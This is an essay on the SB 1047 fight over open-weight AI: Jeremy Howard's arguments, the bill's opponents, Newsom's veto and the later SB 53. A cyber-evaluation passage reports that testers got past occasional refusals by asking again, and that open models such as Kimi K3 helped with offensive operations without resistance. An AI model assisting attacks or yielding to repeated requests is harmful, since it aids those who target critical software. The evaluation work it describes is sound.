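Howard's broadest claim in April was that restricting open-source AI would make it less safe. In June he gave more reasons, arguing that outside experts need the weights to understand how a model behaves, that defenders need strong models to counter attackers, and that a California law would push development elsewhere and turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

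The point about research has good support. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, says that some safety research requires access to weights, including work by one of its own teams. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can use open weights to check a developer's claims, and that defenders can run a model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to another company. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes humans more likely to lose control of an AI system, which is a separate risk from someone misusing it.

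The evidence of danger is mostly about cyberattacks, and it has grown stronger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when one model occasionally refused a task.

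The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for one of the two models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it helped with offensive operations without resistance.

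Openness gives defenders the same abilities as attackers, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. But they also describe how Anthropic first gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models appeared. Defenders can therefore benefit from a powerful model whose weights are not public, but only if the company selects them. Howard's objection to concentrated control still applies to that arrangement.

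Howard was probably right that a general restriction on open models would reduce safety, because so much research depends on them. SB 1047 was much narrower. It would have kept back only very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and researchers could still have studied the others. His claim holds against the actual bill only if the most dangerous open models prevent more harm than they enable, which nobody has measured. Howard ended his June essay by asking how likely it was that an open superintelligent AI would save humanity from extinction, but he gave no estimate.

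## Influence on opponents, the veto and what followed

Howard ended his second June essay by hoping that legislators would vote on SB 1047 "with a full understanding of its meaning and implications". Many of his arguments appear in the letters and statements of the bill's opponents, but almost nobody credited him, and nothing on record links his essays to the veto.

### Who cited Howard

Howard's closest documented contact with the legislature came when the Assembly privacy committee sent him background on the definition of artificial intelligence. He reported receiving it on 19 June 2024, the day after the committee's hearing on the bill, so the exchange came too late to affect the amendments prepared for that hearing. Legislators never made his requested change from "model" to "system".

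The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 opponents for the hearing, plus two groups that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. Neither Howard nor Answer.AI is on the list. All 21 entries are organizations and Howard had written as an individual, so his absence proves little. The committee staff's doubts about fine-tuning are more informative. They resembled Howard's but rested on OpenAI's documentation and the leaked figures for GPT-4.

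One registered opponent, the trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted Howard's April sentence about "undue burdens" on its campaign page, but that sentence makes a general business argument about California's lead in technology. The page took its open-source objection from Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who said that open-source developers would assume indefinite liability for hostile retraining of their models.

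Other opponents made Howard's arguments without naming him. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source, became one of the bill's loudest critics. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued, much as Howard had, that regulation normally begins when a company puts a product in front of consumers, and that legal costs would favor large companies with "armies of lawyers". But the firm also raised constitutional objections that he had not, such as the burden on commerce between states. It thought the bill's definition of artificial intelligence might cover ordinary software tools, which was nearly the opposite of Howard's complaint in June that the definition missed the largest models. This difference suggests that the firm was probably not working from his June essays.

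The closest match to Howard's wording is in a letter of 8 August from Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They wrote that the developer of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. Howard had compared AI models to word processors in April, but the comparison is an obvious one, and Mozilla's introduction to the letter named other critics, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the founders of the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

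The press named the same people. Fortune (2024) listed Ng, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun as the AI luminaries who opposed the bill. By mid-September, 228 people had signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto, including LeCun but not Howard. After the veto, Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) credited eight people by name, none of them Howard, along with "far too many others to name".

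Howard may still have persuaded people who never mentioned him, since blog readers seldom leave a record of what they read. But the arguments he shared with other opponents are weak evidence that he did. Dean Ball had made the open-source case against SB 1047 in February, two months before Howard, and support for regulating how AI is used was common among the bill's critics.

### The quarrel with AI safety advocates

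Better evidence for the influence of Howard's 2023 essay on the "Dislightenment" comes from someone he had criticized. After the fight over SB 1047, a reader on the EA Forum complained that AI safety advocates had caused "completely unnecessary polarisation" by failing to appreciate open-source advocates' fear of concentrated power, and used Howard as the example. A lead author of the white paper Howard had attacked in the essay disagreed, but said that the essay, and the open-source arguments descending from it, had helped people think more clearly about the tradeoffs, and that he often cited it for that reason.

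He did not accept that the white paper had provoked Howard needlessly. He said it had acknowledged each of Howard's major points, and that several of its authors had published work on the danger of concentrated power. He thought Howard found it morally outrageous that developers might need approval to train or release a model, and that a politer paper would not have changed this. But he conceded that the paper should have discussed centralization more.

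The white paper's author recalled an exchange from a 2023 webinar that showed the two camps' real disagreement. The panel asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. The white paper's author thought this avoided the question, because a policy has to allow for the chance that its premise is wrong. That criticism is fair, but it applies to both sides. Supporters of licensing also need to say what should happen if the models turn out to be more like the vote and licensing has already left them controlled by a few companies.

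After listening to the recording again, the reader was far more sympathetic to Howard. The reader also called the SB 1047 debate a disaster zone, and did not blame it entirely on Andreessen Horowitz and the technology's most zealous enthusiasts. The thread shows that Howard had come to represent the open-source side, even to people who wanted to regulate AI, though one thread cannot measure how divided the two camps were.

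### The campaign around the governor

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an account of the lobbying from the bill's supporters, based on anonymous sources. The sources gave much of the credit for the veto to people with long-standing ties to Newsom. According to Alexander, the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan lobbied against the bill. Conway had helped organize technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, and had given $200,000 to oppose it. Alexander described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as the most public and the most dishonest, but perhaps not the one with the most political clout.

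The open-source argument reached national politicians through Li. Alexander quotes a report saying that members of Congress and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited an op-ed in which Li said the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. The June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controlled, so the politicians were relying on an objection the drafters had already addressed. The same report noted that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's startup. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI, and Li was the first he named.

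This account explains who had access to Newsom, but it cannot establish why he vetoed the bill. Its sources had just lost the fight over the bill, and Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed it. Public opinion was apparently not the reason for the veto, since Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

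Alexander was also somewhat pleased that OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed the bill, since many critics had called it a plot by large AI companies to shut out competitors. The companies' opposition is evidence against a plot, but weaker evidence against Howard's prediction that compliance costs would favor established companies, because a company can object to a law that costs it money even if the law would hurt smaller rivals more. The $100 million threshold was the better answer to that prediction.

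### The veto message

In his three-page veto message, Newsom did not mention open source, open weights, developers' liability or the cost of compliance for small companies. He gave two main reasons, and only one resembled an argument Howard had made.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. Howard had complained in April that the bill covered too much. A law that met Newsom's objection would also cover smaller models, including fine-tuned open models whose makers have no legal department, which is close to what Howard feared. Howard did not object to measuring size, since the "covered system" he proposed in June kept a computing threshold.

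Newsom's second reason was that the bill took no account of whether an AI system is "deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. This objection is close to Howard's April proposal to regulate AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. But the California Chamber of Commerce had told the legislature by June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications, and Ng and Andreessen Horowitz said much the same, so Newsom could have taken the point from any of them.

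Alexander found the first reason hard to take seriously, because critics had demanded that the bill spare small models and he doubted anyone had opposed it for doing so. One of his sources read the veto message more generously, as a call to regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Alexander replied that this would not stop a terrorist group from fine-tuning an open model, because the group would not comply with California's rules. Howard had conceded the same weakness in his own proposal.

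Newsom sided with the bill's supporters on other points. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Howard had warned that a California law would push development elsewhere.

### What California enacted instead

Soon after the veto, in a passage Alexander quotes, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. He also warned supporters against allying with unions and other critics of technology to pass "use-based" regulation "of epic proportions". Howard had asked for rules on how AI is used, so the bill's opponents disagreed about what should replace it.

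The next law, SB 53, was close to Ball's suggestion. A working group that Newsom convened reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote its recommendations into the bill. The Senate had already passed a version by 37 votes to 0. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the 5 September text as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

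| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with duties | Those spending over $100 million on more than 10^26 operations | Those using more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Ban if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban; large developers publish how they assess and manage the risk |
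| Full shutdown | Duty for models the developer controls | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

SB 53 has no separate rules for open-weight developers. Howard had wanted the law to treat release and deployment as different acts, but SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. The bill also kept the definition of an "artificial intelligence model" that he had asked legislators to change.

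The practical consequences are much milder than Howard feared in 2024. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can publish the weights of a very large model if it also publishes a short report covering things such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. A larger company must publish and follow a framework for managing those risks, but it largely writes the framework itself. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, a word that allows for companies that plan to publish them. No provision requires a developer to show that other people's modified versions will be safe.

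SB 53 could still reach more developers as computing gets cheaper, because it has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. However, its revenue test exempts smaller developers from most of the requirements. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

The new law also casts some doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. He had faulted SB 1047 for selecting models by size and ignoring where people used them, but he then signed a law that again selects models by the computing used to train them, with no more regard for their use. The two differed most in how much developers had to do and what they could be sued for. This suggests that the burden on developers, which was Howard's subject, mattered more to the veto than Newsom acknowledged in his message. This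 is only an inference, because by then Newsom also had his working group's report and the politics of AI had changed.

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which covers transparency and incident reporting by developers of the largest models. She signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Audits returned in a different form in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on a framework for independent auditing of AI.

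### Open models since the veto

Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from the summer of 2026, Alexander put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and said the gap had been similar for several years. Chinese open models were already visibly strong before the veto. In June 2024 Howard called Meta the creator of the strongest open-source models "outside of China", and he demonstrated fine-tuning on a Chinese model.

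American companies support open weights more readily than they publish their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 but keeps its most capable models closed. In July 2026 a group of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia urged the US government not to restrict open weights prematurely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI soon joined, and more than a hundred companies eventually signed. Anthropic did not, and said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

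The signatories' case is close to the one Howard made in April 2024. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. They also granted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Like Howard, they concluded that a ban was the wrong response. Microsoft and OpenAI now backed views that had looked like one side of a dispute in 2024, though many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that open models make more useful.

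The camps remain suspicious of each other. Alexander wrote that some supporters of open weights blamed AI safety advocates for the talk of restrictions, though most safety organizations had stayed neutral. He was neutral too. He expected criminals to use open models for serious attacks and governments to respond with a ban, so he saw little point in using political capital to push for one sooner.

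None of this can settle whether Howard's predictions about SB 1047 were right, because he predicted what would happen if the bill became law, and it did not. For instance, he expected the bill to push development out of the state. Open-weight leadership did end up in China without the bill, so other causes were enough, but the bill might still have widened the gap by persuading Meta or OpenAI to publish less. Supporters of the bill have the same problem. If someone uses an open model in a major attack, supporters will still have to show that the bill would have covered that model and that its developer would have held it back.

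Counting the models that the bill would have covered is hard because coverage depended on the number of operations used in training and on their cost, which can't be determined from a model's test scores. An efficient developer can come close to the performance of the best closed models while staying under the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

SB 53 is a partial test of Howard's argument. It has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, and companies have continued to defend open weights in public. But a company can sign a letter supporting open weights without publishing a model, and SB 53 omits the liability and the ban on risky releases that worried Howard most.

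Howard had predicted that the restrictions would drive talented people away, but he gave no example. Before Newsom decided on the bill, Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the open-source AI company Nous Research, wrote in the *Open Letter* that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047. This is only one company, and Quesnelle was trying to persuade the governor at the time.
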